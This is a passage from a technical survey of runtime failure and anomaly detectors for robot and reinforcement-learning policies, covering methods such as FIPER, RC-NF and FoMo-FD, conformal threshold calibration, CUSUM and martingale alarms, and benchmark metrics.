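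Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures a monitor detects and the share of successful runs it passes, so guessing gives 50 percent. The best score in each setting had an average balanced accuracy of about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on the real robots. A designer has to choose a score before seeing any failures, so accuracy in practice would probably be lower. logpZO was the most consistent score, ranking among the top three in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons, compared with 10 for RND and 9 for STAC.

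logpZO needed 0.04 seconds per time step in the nut task, while STAC needed 1.45 seconds. STAC also usually raised its alarm later than a successful run would have finished. logpZO's alarms often matched visible events, such as the nut slipping from the gripper.

Xu and colleagues found that the learned scores sometimes depended more on simple readings, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images. Some monitors also flagged nearly every successful run with the unfamiliar towels. Many of those runs were slow or jerky, so the observations were unusual even though the robot completed the task.

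### FIPER: observations and actions together

FIPER, the monitor from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, tries to avoid such false alarms by also measuring uncertainty in the policy's actions. It computes an RND score from the policy's internal features and an entropy score from its actions. It sums each score over a short window of recent steps and predicts a failure only when both sums exceed their thresholds.

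FIPER samples many action chunks for the same observation. At each future step, it sorts the planned positions into bins and computes their entropy, a measure of how widely they are spread over the bins. If half of the samples pass 10 centimetres to the left of an obstacle and half pass 10 centimetres to the right, the standard deviation is 10 centimetres, but the samples fill only two bins, so the entropy is log 2, or 0.7 nats. If the samples were spread evenly over twenty bins between those positions, the standard deviation would fall to about 6 centimetres, but the entropy would rise to 3.0 nats. Entropy therefore distinguishes having two clear plans from having no clear plan.

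FIPER's tests covered five tasks: sorting blocks, stacking blocks, pushing a T-shaped object, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. Its average balanced accuracy was 0.78, compared with 0.69 for logpZO and 0.68 for STAC. Entropy alone reached 0.74 and RND alone 0.67, so the action signal contributed more than the observation signal. Results varied greatly by task. logpZO reached 0.92 for pushing a chair but only 0.55 for pushing the T-shaped object, and it slightly outperformed FIPER in sorting.

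Requiring both signals before raising an alarm reduced false alarms. With the thresholds that gave FIPER its best overall result, it detected 91 percent of failures and gave false alarms on 35 percent of successful runs. When either signal could raise the alarm, it detected every failure but gave false alarms on 95 percent of successful runs. The results for all the methods use the window lengths and threshold types that worked best on the test tasks, so performance would probably be somewhat worse on a new task.

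FIPER also misses failures in which the policy is confident but wrong. For example, if the robot reaches for the wrong object with low action entropy, FIPER raises no alarm, however unusual the image is.

### RC-NF: object points given the robot's state

The next monitor replaced whole-image features with the positions of the objects that the robot handles. In Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RC-NF*, a segmentation network outlines these objects in the video, and the monitor places a grid of points on each outline. A normalizing flow then estimates the density of the points over a short window, given the robot's state and the task:

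p(points | robot state, task).

The flow's affine coupling layers split the window along the time axis, and the networks inside them also receive the robot state and task. The anomaly score is the full negative log density. Each task has its own centre in the noise space, so a movement that is normal for one task can get a low density when the robot should be doing another.

Zhou and colleagues trained the flow on 50 demonstrations for each of ten simulated household tasks, then tested it on three types of anomaly:

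- The gripper stays open when it should grasp an object.
- The object slips because the gripper loses all friction.
- The robot moves a book towards the wrong compartment.

They compared it with FAIL-Detect's flow-matching monitor and with three vision-language models, which are trained on images and text. The vision-language models rated the scene once per second on a scale from normal to strongly abnormal. The table shows the AUROC.

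| Monitor | Gripper open | Object slips | Wrong compartment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC-NF | 0.931 | 0.920 | 0.968 | 0.931 |
| GPT-5 | 0.914 | 0.894 | 0.490 | 0.850 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.875 | 0.855 | 0.529 | 0.821 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.864 | 0.863 | 0.517 | 0.819 |
| FAIL-Detect | 0.788 | 0.667 | 0.656 | 0.718 |

The vision-language models detected failed grasps well but did no better than chance when the book went to the wrong compartment. All three date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

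An open gripper doesn't move the object, so the object's position is unusual only in relation to the arm. When Zhou and colleagues removed the robot state from the model's inputs, the AUROC for detecting an open gripper fell from 0.931 to 0.633. Removing the task input lowered the AUROC for detecting the wrong compartment from 0.968 to 0.814. Removing the part of the network that tracks how the objects move relative to each other lowered it to 0.102, which means the flow usually rated the wrong compartment as more normal than the right one.

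RC-NF had an advantage in this comparison because its object points came from the simulator, without the errors of a real segmentation network. On a real arm, it used a segmentation network and responded within 100 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. In one run, the robot was supposed to put a ball in a drawer, but the drawer closed unexpectedly, and RC-NF stopped the arm so that a person or a language model could make a new plan. In another, someone took the ball out of the gripper and put it back on the table, and RC-NF sent the arm back to its starting position to try again. These demonstrations don't measure how often the monitor would miss a real failure or raise a false alarm.

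### FoMo-FD: the next image given the commands

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, applied flow matching to transitions between images. Their monitor, FoMo-FD, doesn't need to outline objects, which can be difficult in surgical scenes. It works as follows:

1. A pretrained vision network and a variational autoencoder compress each camera image to 2,048 numbers.
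2. A flow-matching network learns the distribution of the compressed image four steps ahead, given the last four images and the four actions commanded in between.
3. In operation, the monitor waits for the new image, carries its compressed version back to noise under the same conditions, and uses the squared length of the noise vector as the score.

The final step is the same as in logpZO, but the flow depends on recent images and actions. For example, a needle lying still is normal, but it is suspicious if the robot has just tried to lift it.

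Huang and colleagues tested FoMo-FD on two simulated and two real tasks with a surgical research robot: picking up a needle, placing a ring over a post, pulling back artificial tissue and inserting a small tube called a shunt. The test set contained 80 successful runs and 320 failed runs, which covered 20 types of failure. The policies caused 90 of the failures, and the researchers induced the other 230.

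With a camera on the robot's wrist, FoMo-FD detected 95.6 percent of failures and raised false alarms in 2.5 percent of successful runs. logpZO detected 61.9 percent with the same false-alarm rate. That rate is based on two false alarms in 80 runs, so its 95 percent confidence interval is wide, at about 0.7 to 8.7 percent. Across four training runs, FoMo-FD averaged 93.4 percent detection and 4.7 percent false alarms. When it detected a failure, the alarm came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began.

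When Huang and colleagues removed the commanded actions, detection fell to 83.4 percent. The table shows the number of runs detected from the wrist camera for several types of failure.

| Failure | Runs | FoMo-FD | Without actions | logpZO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood obscures the needle scene | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Needle slips in the gripper | 20 | 20 | 19 | 4 |
| Ring slips in the gripper | 20 | 20 | 13 | 2 |
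| Robot carries out commands inaccurately | 20 | 20 | 11 | 6 |
| Camera image freezes | 10 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Shunt is misaligned at insertion | 10 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

All three monitors detected the blood because it made each image look unusual. A frozen camera repeats an ordinary image, so the fault becomes apparent only when the robot should be moving. Huang and colleagues note that a simple dedicated check would also detect a frozen camera.

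FoMo-FD was much less effective with a fixed camera that showed the whole workspace. It detected 46.2 percent of failures with no false alarms, while logpZO detected 47.2 percent with 2.5 percent false alarms. Most failures happen near the tip of the instrument, which takes up little of the fixed camera's image.

A conditional score can also miss a run that was abnormal from the start. When the needle began in an unfamiliar place, FoMo-FD detected 3 of 20 failures using the fixed camera, and logpZO detected 19. The needle's movement may have been plausible given the unusual earlier images. Transition densities have the same weakness. Raising an alarm when either score was high increased detection with the fixed camera to 64.1 percent, with no false alarms in the runs compared.

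The choice of score affected failure detection even with the same trained network. Huang and colleagues also used the network to predict a single future image and measured the prediction error. On wrist-camera images, this error detected only 19.7 percent of failures, with 7.5 percent false alarms. Several different images can follow the same action, so a single prediction can be far from a normal outcome. The variation among 16 sampled predictions detected 4.1 percent of failures, because it reflects the network's uncertainty but does not depend on the image that actually followed.

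### Robot-WATCHDOG: distance to demonstrated paths

Rolland and colleagues found that a method with no training could do better than learned densities. Like RC-NF, their system tracks objects in the video, but it records only the position of each object's centre. Its simpler score, TPC, measures how far each object is from the nearest path that the same kind of object followed in a demonstration. It gives recent deviations more weight and adds a penalty if objects do not move together in the usual way. A second score, GnnT, uses a neural network to predict the objects' next 15 positions from the last 20 frames, and measures the prediction error.

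The tests covered four tasks from the existing BotFails collection and two new tasks: setting a table and sorting waste on a conveyor belt. The table shows average precision for individual time steps, averaged over the tasks in each collection. Random guessing would give a value equal to the share of failure steps.

| Score | BotFails | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TPC | 0.811 | 0.810 |
| GnnT | 0.623 | 0.648 |
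| logpZO | 0.435 | 0.329 |
| Log density with the divergence | 0.310 | 0.207 |
| Guessing | 0.280 | 0.221 |

logpZO did better than TPC on only one of the six tasks, storing dishes, with 0.670 compared with 0.639. In sorting groceries, logpZO was no better than guessing, at 0.189. The policy can put a familiar item in the wrong box with an ordinary movement, and this barely changes the features of the whole image.

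The comparison between logpZO and TPC changed both the score and the input, with logpZO using general observation features and TPC using the positions of named objects. The distance to the nearest demonstrated path is also closely related to nearest-neighbour distance, which ranks inputs by a local density estimate. These results therefore do not show that density estimation is a poor approach.

Rolland and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which a normalizing flow and the GnnT predictor used the same type of object-based network. The flow's average precision was 0.782 in table setting and 0.486 in waste sorting, compared with 0.800 and 0.497 for the predictor. These differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. In waste sorting, the predictor had a clearer advantage at the chosen thresholds. It detected 82 percent of failure steps and the flow detected 70 percent,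 while both correctly classified about 80 percent of normal steps.

The flow's results also varied more between training runs. Rolland and colleagues describe training the whole model to maximize likelihood, which may explain the variation. Wellhausen and colleagues found that training an encoder and flow together ruined detection.

TPC tracks only the centres of objects, so it cannot detect an object that is in the right place but turned the wrong way. It also doesn't suit towels, ropes or liquids, which have no fixed shape to track. On the conveyor belt, where objects never start from quite the same positions, GnnT had a higher AUROC than TPC (0.854 compared with 0.762).

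### Why the results differ

Input features explain much of the difference in performance. On the new table-setting task, logpZO had an average precision of 0.266 with general observation features, while the flow with object-based features reached 0.782. The two flows also differ in other ways, but TPC and GnnT, which also use object positions, did well on this task too. RC-NF's large lead over FAIL-Detect may have the same cause. Object positions exclude lighting and background, which vary without affecting the task.

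The amount of training data also varied. FIPER trained logpZO on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. Huang and colleagues had 250 demonstrations to train it on for each simulated task and 100 for each real one. A flow over hundreds of features may be unreliable with only ten runs, while a nearest-path distance can work with a few good examples. However, TPC also led on the table-setting task, for which Rolland and colleagues had 100 demonstrations, so a shortage of data cannot be the whole explanation.

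Researchers who propose a new monitor usually test older ones too, often with changes. Zhou and colleagues kept FAIL-Detect's published settings, which its developers had chosen for other tasks. *SAFE* (2025), which trains monitors on both successes and failures, changed logpZO to use both as well. It fitted one model to successful runs and another to failed ones, and used the difference between their scores. This version may detect failures better when failure data exist, but it no longer tests whether a monitor can be trained on successful runs alone.

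FIPER's action score also did much worse in another group's tests. Huang and colleagues adapted it to their surgical policies, and it detected only 29.4 percent of failures. Requiring a second alarm as well could not have raised that rate. FIPER was designed for diffusion and flow-matching policies. The surgical policies generate actions differently, so their sampled actions may reveal less about uncertainty.

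*Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) tested monitors for a vision-language-action model, a robot policy that also takes written instructions. On a standard set of simulated tasks, logpZO had a balanced accuracy of 66 percent, compared with 76 percent for a classifier from *SAFE*. On a modified version of those tasks, the figures were 75 and 90 percent. Unlike logpZO, the classifier was trained on labelled failures, so its lead reflects the value of those labels as much as any weakness in the flow model.

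*VLA-FAIL* (2026) compared the Mahalanobis distance, RND and logpZO on the same features from a vision-language-action model, which removed feature choice as a source of disagreement. RND performed about as well as the Mahalanobis distance on most real-robot tasks, while logpZO's results were inconsistent. The Mahalanobis detector took 70 minutes to prepare, compared with 153 for RND and 183 for logpZO. With those features, training a flow took longer than fitting a single Gaussian and brought no consistent benefit.

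## Setting alarm thresholds

Designers usually have to choose a monitor's alarm threshold using only normal runs. How strict the threshold must be depends on whether they want to limit false alarms per time step or per run.

### False alarms per step and per run

A common rule is to set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from normal time steps. Mittag and colleagues used it for nearly all the detectors they compared, and about 5 percent of the steps in new normal runs exceeded the threshold, as intended. At that rate, a normal run of 500 steps would have false alarms on about 25 steps. If the steps were independent, the chance of a run with no false alarm would be 0.95⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 140 billion.

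Real scores aren't independent: high scores tend to cluster, so some normal runs will have many false alarms and others none. In the extreme case, the score exceeds the threshold at every step in one run out of twenty and never in the other nineteen. The false alarm rate per step is still 5 percent, but 95 percent of runs have no false alarm. An operator therefore can't tell from the rate per step how many runs the monitor will interrupt.

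A stricter percentile is hard to estimate from a few dozen runs. If steps were independent, keeping 95 percent of 500-step runs free of false alarms would require a per-step false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000. Thirty recorded runs contain only 15,000 steps, so the one or two highest scores would determine the threshold.

### Conformal calibration on whole runs

Conformal calibration avoids this problem by using one number per run:

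1. Record N normal runs that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Take the highest score from each run.
3. Sort these N scores from lowest to highest.
4. Use the score at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold, where α is the acceptable share of normal runs with a false alarm.

Huang and colleagues calibrated their surgical monitor, FoMo-FD, with N = 19 successful runs per task and α = 0.05. The threshold is the score at position 20 × 0.95 = 19 in ascending order, which is the largest of the 19 scores. If a new successful run comes from the same process as the other 19, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to contain the highest score. The new run therefore exceeds the threshold with probability at most 1 in 20. This holds for any distribution of scores, even if the steps within a run are dependent.

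Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent requires at least 19 calibration runs, and guaranteeing 1 percent requires at least 99. The guarantee is an average over the calibration sets the designer might have recorded. With 19 runs, about one set in seven gives an actual false-alarm rate above 10 percent. With 999 runs, the actual rate is usually within 1.4 percentage points of 5 percent.

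Huang and colleagues checked how much their results depended on the choice of calibration runs by randomly splitting the successful runs 500 times. The share of failures detected with the wrist camera averaged 94.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. Each camera had its own threshold and a 5 percent limit on false alarms, so stopping the robot when either camera raised an alarm could interrupt up to 10 percent of successful runs.

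Conformal calibration limits the rate of false alarms but does not limit how many anomalies the monitor misses. A monitor that assigned each run a random score would meet the 5 percent limit on false alarms but detect only about 5 percent of failures.

### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the joint probability of the runs doesn't depend on their order. Whole runs can be exchangeable as long as the robot, its task and its surroundings stay the same, but time steps within a run are not, since a landing always follows a descent. New lighting, a worn joint or a policy update can break exchangeability. A better policy may set off false alarms because it visits different states than the old one.

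For the same reason, human demonstrations are a poor substitute for the policy's own runs. Huang and colleagues compared the highest scores in successful policy runs with those in demonstrations that the monitor had not trained on. The policy runs had medians 2.2 to 8.4 percent lower, and their scores varied less.

Some methods allow for a limited change in conditions. In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) calculate how the size of the permissible change depends on the amount of calibration data and the desired confidence. Suppose, for example, that the new conditions change the probability of any event by at most 2 percentage points. Calibrating with α = 0.03 then keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5 percent, but requires at least 33 runs instead of 19. However, designers rarely know in advance how large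 the change will be.

### Thresholds that vary over time

A constant threshold has to allow for the highest scores that occur anywhere in a normal run. Suppose a robot's score stays below 3 while its arm moves through open space but can reach 14 when the gripper touches an object. With a constant threshold of 14, a score of 8 in open space raises no alarm, although it is far above normal for that stage. A time-varying threshold could be about 3 at first and rise to 14 when contact is due.

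Xu and colleagues' FAIL-Detect framework sets such a threshold using two groups of successful runs. It uses the first group to compute the average score at each time step and, in one version, a scale for how much scores vary at that step. For each run in the second group, it finds the largest deviation from the average at any step, relative to the scale if there is one. The 95th percentile of these deviations determines how far above the average the threshold lies. Each run contributes only its largest deviation, so the guarantee again covers whole runs.

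The guarantee holds only if the second group has enough runs. When Xu and colleagues calibrated for a crumpled towel, that group had only 13. Even a threshold based on the largest of 13 deviations leaves a 1 in 14 chance of a false alarm, or about 7 percent, so they could not guarantee the nominal 5 percent.

Huang and colleagues compared constant and time-varying thresholds on the same runs. The table shows the percentage of failed runs detected and, after the slash, the percentage of successful runs with a false alarm.

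| Monitor | Constant threshold | Time-varying threshold |
|---|---|---|
| FoMo-FD, wrist camera | 95.6 / 2.5 | 87.5 / 0.0 |
| FoMo-FD, fixed camera | 46.2 / 0.0 | 50.6 / 5.0 |
| logpZO, wrist camera | 61.9 / 2.5 | 65.3 / 1.2 |
| logpZO, fixed camera | 47.2 / 2.5 | 53.4 / 1.2 |
| Entropy of planned actions | 29.4 / 0.0 | 10.0 / 17.5 |

For FoMo-FD with the wrist camera, the constant threshold looks better than the time-varying one. It detected 26 more of the 320 failures, and false alarms differed by only two runs out of 80. The time-varying threshold slightly improved logpZO. FoMo-FD may benefit less from a time-varying threshold because it already uses recent images and actions, so its normal scores may depend less on the stage of the task. Zhou and colleagues also chose a constant threshold for RC-NF, because they had trained it to give steady scores throughout a normal demonstration.

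Time-varying thresholds can also speed up alarms. When Xu and colleagues used one with STAC, which measures how much successive action plans disagree, alarms came earlier in all eight simulated settings. In the nut task, the average alarm moved from step 352 to step 119, while a successful run took about 151 steps. However, their weighted accuracy measure improved in only five of the eight settings.

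Like ACTI's correction for each time step, a time-varying threshold works only if runs keep to a similar schedule.

Xu and colleagues found that thresholds set in familiar conditions didn't always work in new ones. They still worked well in simulation after the camera moved, but most monitors did worse with them on the real robots. Recalibrating with successful runs from the new setting helped, but someone has to notice the change and collect those runs first. Recalibration also makes slow or jerky behaviour count as normal if it still completes the task. Xu and colleagues suggest that such runs should perhaps count as failures.

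### Combining evidence from many steps

A small fault may raise scores slightly for many steps without ever producing an extreme one. Cai and Koutsoukos also warn that judging each input separately can cause too many false alarms. Both problems are reasons to combine scores over time.

#### Moving averages

The simplest way to make a small but lasting increase in anomaly scores easier to detect is to average the most recent scores. If normal scores are independent, the average of 20 has a standard deviation about 4.5 times smaller than that of a single score, so the increase stands out more clearly. However, averaging delays detection, because most of the scores in the window are still normal just after a fault begins.

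Mittag and colleagues measured the trade-off between accuracy and delay for ACTI, their transition detector, using faults of medium severity. Lengthening the window from 1 step to 20 raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 and the average detection delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. At 20 steps per second, the extra delay is 0.2 seconds, and a car at 90 km/h travels 5 metres in that time. A window of 5 steps kept most of the gain in accuracy with less delay than a window of 20.

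#### Cumulative sums

The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, adds up how far the scores exceed their normal average:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + A_t − m − k).

Here A_t is the anomaly score at step t, m is the average normal score, and k is a small allowance. The sum S starts at 0, and the monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold. With k = 0 and every score 0.5 above average, S grows by 0.5 per step and reaches a threshold of 5 after 10 steps. A single score 3 above average raises S from 0 to only 3, too low for an alarm. Because S cannot fall below zero, a long period of low scores doesn't delay a later alarm.

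Nasvytis and colleagues combined CUSUM with their time-series detector, DEXTER, to make DEXTER+C. It has no allowance, so S can drift upward in normal operation. If normal scores are independent with a standard deviation of 1, S averages about 17 after 500 steps, so a threshold of 5 would soon cause false alarms. To limit this drift, designers commonly set the allowance, k, to half the increase they want to detect. In the example, k = 0.25 would keep S lower in normal operation, but the alarm would take 20 steps instead of 10.

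DEXTER+C adds up anomaly scores using CUSUM. Its threshold is set from the highest sum in each held-out normal run, with a target of false alarms in 1 percent of runs. In the simplest test with correlated noise, it raised the alarm after an average of 20 steps. The one-step prediction detector PEDM, also combined with CUSUM, went the full 200 steps without an alarm, since adding up scores helps only if the fault raises them. For severe disturbances in CartPole, PEDM with CUSUM took 1 to 3 steps to raise the alarm, while DEXTER+C took 50 to 200.

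In Mittag and colleagues' tests, DEXTER+C took 132 steps on average to raise an alarm, and plain DEXTER took 46. This comparison favours DEXTER because its threshold allowed false alarms in 5 percent of normal steps, while DEXTER+C's allowed them in 5 percent of normal runs. With a 5 percent chance of a false alarm at each step, even independent random scores would raise their first alarm after 20 steps on average.

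#### Conformal martingales

Conformal martingales treat the evidence as a series of bets. The monitor first turns each score into a p-value, the share of calibration scores that are at least as high. If 4 of 100 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 0.04. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) uses these martingales to detect when data start to come from a different distribution.

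The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and, after each p-value p, multiplies it by εp^(ε−1), where ε is a number between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, the factor is 0.5/√p, so a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5 and a p-value of 1 halves it. If the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the factor averages 1, which makes the bet fair. The chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) uses α = 0.001, so the alarm goes off when the stake reaches 1,000. A fault that produced a p-value of 0.05 at every step would multiply the stake by about 2.24 each time and push it past 1,000 in nine steps.

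The bound holds however long the monitor runs. *WATCH* (2025) classifies these martingales as methods that allow arbitrary stopping times, so an operator can check the stake after every p-value and stop at any point.

The basic version is slow to detect a fault after a long normal period, because the stake usually shrinks when nothing is wrong. After 500 normal steps, the stake would typically be around 10⁻⁴², and the fault in the example would take about 120 steps just to bring it back to 1. Versions that combine bets with different starting times reduce this delay.

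For robots, a more serious problem is that the time steps in a run are not exchangeable. A rare but normal manoeuvre can produce many small p-values in a row and cause a false alarm. The bound is more likely to hold if each run contributes one p-value, based on the run's highest score. The martingale can then detect gradual changes between runs, such as wear, and show that the monitor needs recalibration. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) applies several martingales to different features to help find the cause. For example, if the martingale for camera images grows but the one for joint readings does not, the likely cause is the camera or the lighting.

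### Responding to an alarm

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop, as DEXTER+C does, but stopping can be dangerous for a car in a motorway lane or a surgical robot holding tissue. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest that a car could park at the side of the road instead.

Another option is a fallback controller, like the slower method that takes over control of the magnets in Saxena and Scheinker's accelerator. Cai and Koutsoukos propose switching to a different controller or to human supervision. A person may need several seconds to understand the situation, so the alarm has to come early enough to allow for that.

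RC-NF first moves the arm back towards its starting position and triggers replanning only if that isn't enough. The policy regains control once the anomaly score falls below the threshold. Using the same threshold to take control away and to return it could make the system switch back and forth when the score is near the threshold. A lower threshold for returning control would reduce this risk.

A fallback controller can also keep the alarm active. It may move the robot in ways that are safe but rare in the policy's own runs, so a density fitted to those runs would give those movements high anomaly scores. The designer may need a separate density, or a different test, to decide when the policy can resume.

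The best threshold depends on what happens when an alarm goes off. A false alarm that causes a two-second pause does little harm, so the designer can accept many of them to catch more failures. If every alarm interrupts a surgeon, the threshold has to allow fewer false alarms.

### Lyapunov density models

By the time a state has low density, the system may no longer be able to return to familiar states. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, therefore estimate whether it can stay in familiar states from now on. For a state s₀ and action a₀, their model computes

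G(s₀, a₀) = min over later actions of max over t ≥ 0 of [−log p(s_t, a_t)].

This is the highest anomaly score the system will reach, now or later, if it chooses the best possible actions after a₀. The name comes from Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system can stay close to a resting point.

Suppose braking late has an anomaly score of 2 now but leads to a skid in which every possible action scores at least 9. Braking early scores 4 now, and the car can then keep all later scores at or below 4. A threshold of 5 on the density model's current score would allow both actions, and late braking would count as the more normal one. G is at least 9 for late braking and 4 for early braking, so a limit of 5 on G rules out only late braking.

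Checking the density over a fixed number of planned steps doesn't fully solve the problem. For any such number, Kang and colleagues construct an example in which the system can no longer avoid entering a low-density state just after the last planned step. This happens even if the planner knows the density and the effects of every action exactly.

Training starts with G(s, a) = −log p(s, a) and repeatedly applies the update

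G(s, a) ← max{−log p(s, a), γ min over a′ of G(s′, a′)},

where s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. Each update carries unavoidable high scores one step back to the actions that lead to them. The procedure resembles the training of Q(s, a) in offline reinforcement learning, but it tracks the worst future score instead of the total future reward. In practice, a normalizing flow estimates the density, one network learns G and another learns which action makes G smallest.

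If each action has only one possible outcome, G is exact, and γ is 1, a system that starts with G below a limit can always choose actions that keep its anomaly score below that limit. A discount factor below 1 weakens this guarantee over time. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 5 on the anomaly score loosens to 13.7 after 100 steps, even without other errors. Errors in the density also carry over to G, so if the flow assigns high density to a stalled robot, stalling may count as safe under G.

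Kang and colleagues used G to restrict a planner rather than to raise alarms. The planner controlled a simulated hopping robot using a learned model of its motion and could choose only actions for which G was below a limit. With a loose limit, the robot often fell because the planner relied on the motion model where it was inaccurate. With a moderate limit, the robot hopped to its target. With a very strict limit, the robot stayed in familiar states by standing still and never reached the target.

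## How detectors are tested and how they compare

A detector's AUROC is the same whether anomalies are common or rare, but a larger share of its alarms are false when anomalies are rare. Test results also depend on how strong the faults are and when in a run they begin. Since 2021, researchers have built several benchmarks (standard sets of tasks and faults), and the newest ones control for some of these factors.

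### Metrics beyond AUROC

With its wrist camera, the surgical monitor FoMo-FD detected about 95 percent of failures and raised false alarms in about 2.5 percent of normal runs. In that test, 320 of the 400 runs were failures, so more than 99 percent of the alarms were real. If only one run in 1,000 were a failure, a monitor with the same rates would detect 95 of the 100 failures in 100,000 runs. It would also raise about 2,500 false alarms, so only 3.7 percent of its alarms would be real.

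For half of the alarms to be real at this frequency, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent. Demonstrating a rate that low with 95 percent confidence takes about 3,000 normal runs with no false alarms, while FoMo-FD's test had 80 normal runs.

Precision, the share of flagged inputs that are anomalous, depends on how common anomalies are. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) averages precision over all levels of recall (the true-positive rate), and is nearly the same as the average precision used for road anomalies. In the earlier example, four normal steps scored 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four faulty steps scored 4, 5, 7 and 9. The AUROC was 0.875, and the average precision is 0.89. With ten times as many normal steps and the same mix of scores, the AUROC stays at 0.875 but the average precision drops to 0.63, because ten normal steps instead of one now score higher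 than the faulty steps at 4 and 5. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of anomalous inputs, so AUPRC values from tests with different shares are not comparable.

Another common metric is the false-positive rate at 95 percent detection. This is the share of normal steps that a detector flags when its threshold is just low enough to flag 95 percent of the anomalous steps. Random guessing gives 95 percent. The metric can expose weaknesses that AUROC does not show, because the anomalies that are hardest to detect determine the threshold. For the stuck engine in LunarLander, a kernel density estimate (KDE) had an AUROC of 0.919, but Mittag and colleagues found that it flagged 51 percent of normal steps at this threshold. A designer with only normal data cannot set a threshold this way, so the metric is useful for comparing detectors but not for operating one.

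Detection delay is the number of steps from the start of an anomaly to the first alarm. Mittag and colleagues count a missed anomaly as if the alarm came at the end of the run. If 334 steps remain when each anomaly begins, a detector that finds half of the anomalies after 10 steps and misses the rest has an average delay of 172 steps, although all of its alarms came after 10 steps.

Detection delays can be compared only if the detectors have similar false-alarm rates. In one test, the transition detector PEDM ranked faulty steps better than any other detector but took 272 steps on average to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score in held-out normal data, while most of the other detectors used a high percentile.

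### The first benchmarks

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the physics of simple control tasks, such as gravity in CartPole, and corrupted the images in visual ones, such as by adding noise and blur to the video game Pong. They compared three methods that use a network's uncertainty as the anomaly score, and ensembles gave the best and most consistent results.

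Danesh and Fern's benchmark from the same year covered more kinds of fault. Aljaafari and colleagues list four sensor faults (random noise, sensor shutdown, wrong calibration and slow drift) and four changes in dynamics (wind from the left, wind from the right, altered gravity and an altered body). Haider and colleagues later added disturbed actions, heavier body parts and outside forces, each in minor and severe versions.

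Nasvytis and colleagues objected that the noise in these tests was independent from step to step and that most of the other changes were constant. For their tests with correlated noise, they chose three noise levels that lowered the policy's reward by about 1, 25 and 50 percent, and trained a separate policy for each. The strength of the noise is therefore set by its effect on the task, although the anomaly is the correlation in the noise, not the noise itself.

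### Score drift and matched-time evaluation

In these tests, the anomaly began at a random step and lasted until the end of the run. Nasvytis and colleagues counted the steps before it as normal and the steps after it as anomalous, so late steps were more likely to be anomalous than early ones. A detector that outputs only the time step number would have an AUROC of about 0.83 if all runs are pooled, and 1.0 if each run is evaluated separately. Any detector whose scores rise during normal runs has some of the same advantage.

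Score drift may explain why DEEDEE, the detector with two features per reading, detected severe disturbances no better than minor ones in Pusher, a simulated arm task. Aljaafari and colleagues used the same procedure, and DEEDEE's AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.85 in nine of ten tests, which included both minor and severe disturbances. DEXTER showed the same pattern in CartPole. Scoring runs without any disturbance would show how much of DEEDEE's result comes from drift.

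OOD-RL-Bench, which Mittag and colleagues released in July 2026, includes such a check. They tested eight detectors on nine faults in LunarLander, with twenty flights per fault, and each fault began a third of the way through a flight of 500 steps. Five of the faults alter the recorded readings after the flight:

- random noise
- readings set to zero
- readings shuffled over time
- a sudden shift to a new range
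- a delay

The other four act during the flight, so the policy reacts to them:

- a stuck engine
- enlarged movements, in which every change of state is larger than normal
- movements that are larger only after a main-engine command
- movements that gradually become larger

One detector measures how quickly a flight diverges from the most similar stretch of normal flight, a quantity called Lyapunov divergence. It had an average AUROC of 0.90 when distinguishing steps before each fault began from steps after. Mittag and colleagues then labelled the late steps of fault-free flights as anomalous, and the AUROC was still 0.81. Most of the detector's apparent success therefore came from scores that rise late in any flight.

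Matched-time evaluation controls for scores that change during a normal flight. It compares each score after a fault begins with the score at the same time step of a normal flight that started from the same random seed. If normal scores rise from 1 to 5 during a flight and the fault adds nothing, comparing late steps with early ones gives an AUROC of 1, while comparing scores at the same step gives 0.5. With matched times, the AUROC for Lyapunov divergence fell from 0.90 to 0.54, close to chance, and PEDM's fell from 0.935 to 0.874.

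Drift can also make a detector look worse than it is. The KDE's scores tended to fall during normal flights, and its AUROC on the fault-free flights was 0.376. The benchmark also reports a drift-corrected AUROC, which is the original AUROC minus the fault-free AUROC plus 0.5. This correction is a poor substitute for matching, since it would still give Lyapunov divergence about 0.59.

In November 2026, Mittag and colleagues repeated the fault-free check with fifteen detectors in six environments. Eight of them, including PEDM and ACTI, separated early from late steps even though no run contained an anomaly. ACTI did so even though it already corrects its scores for the time step.

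Matching by time has a weakness when a fault acts during the flight. A lander with a faulty engine may still be descending at a step when its normal counterpart has already touched down. Their scores can then differ because they are in different phases of the flight, not because the motion is unusual. Mittag and colleagues deliberately count these differences as part of the fault, which is reasonable for a monitor that only has to detect that something is wrong.

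### Fault strength

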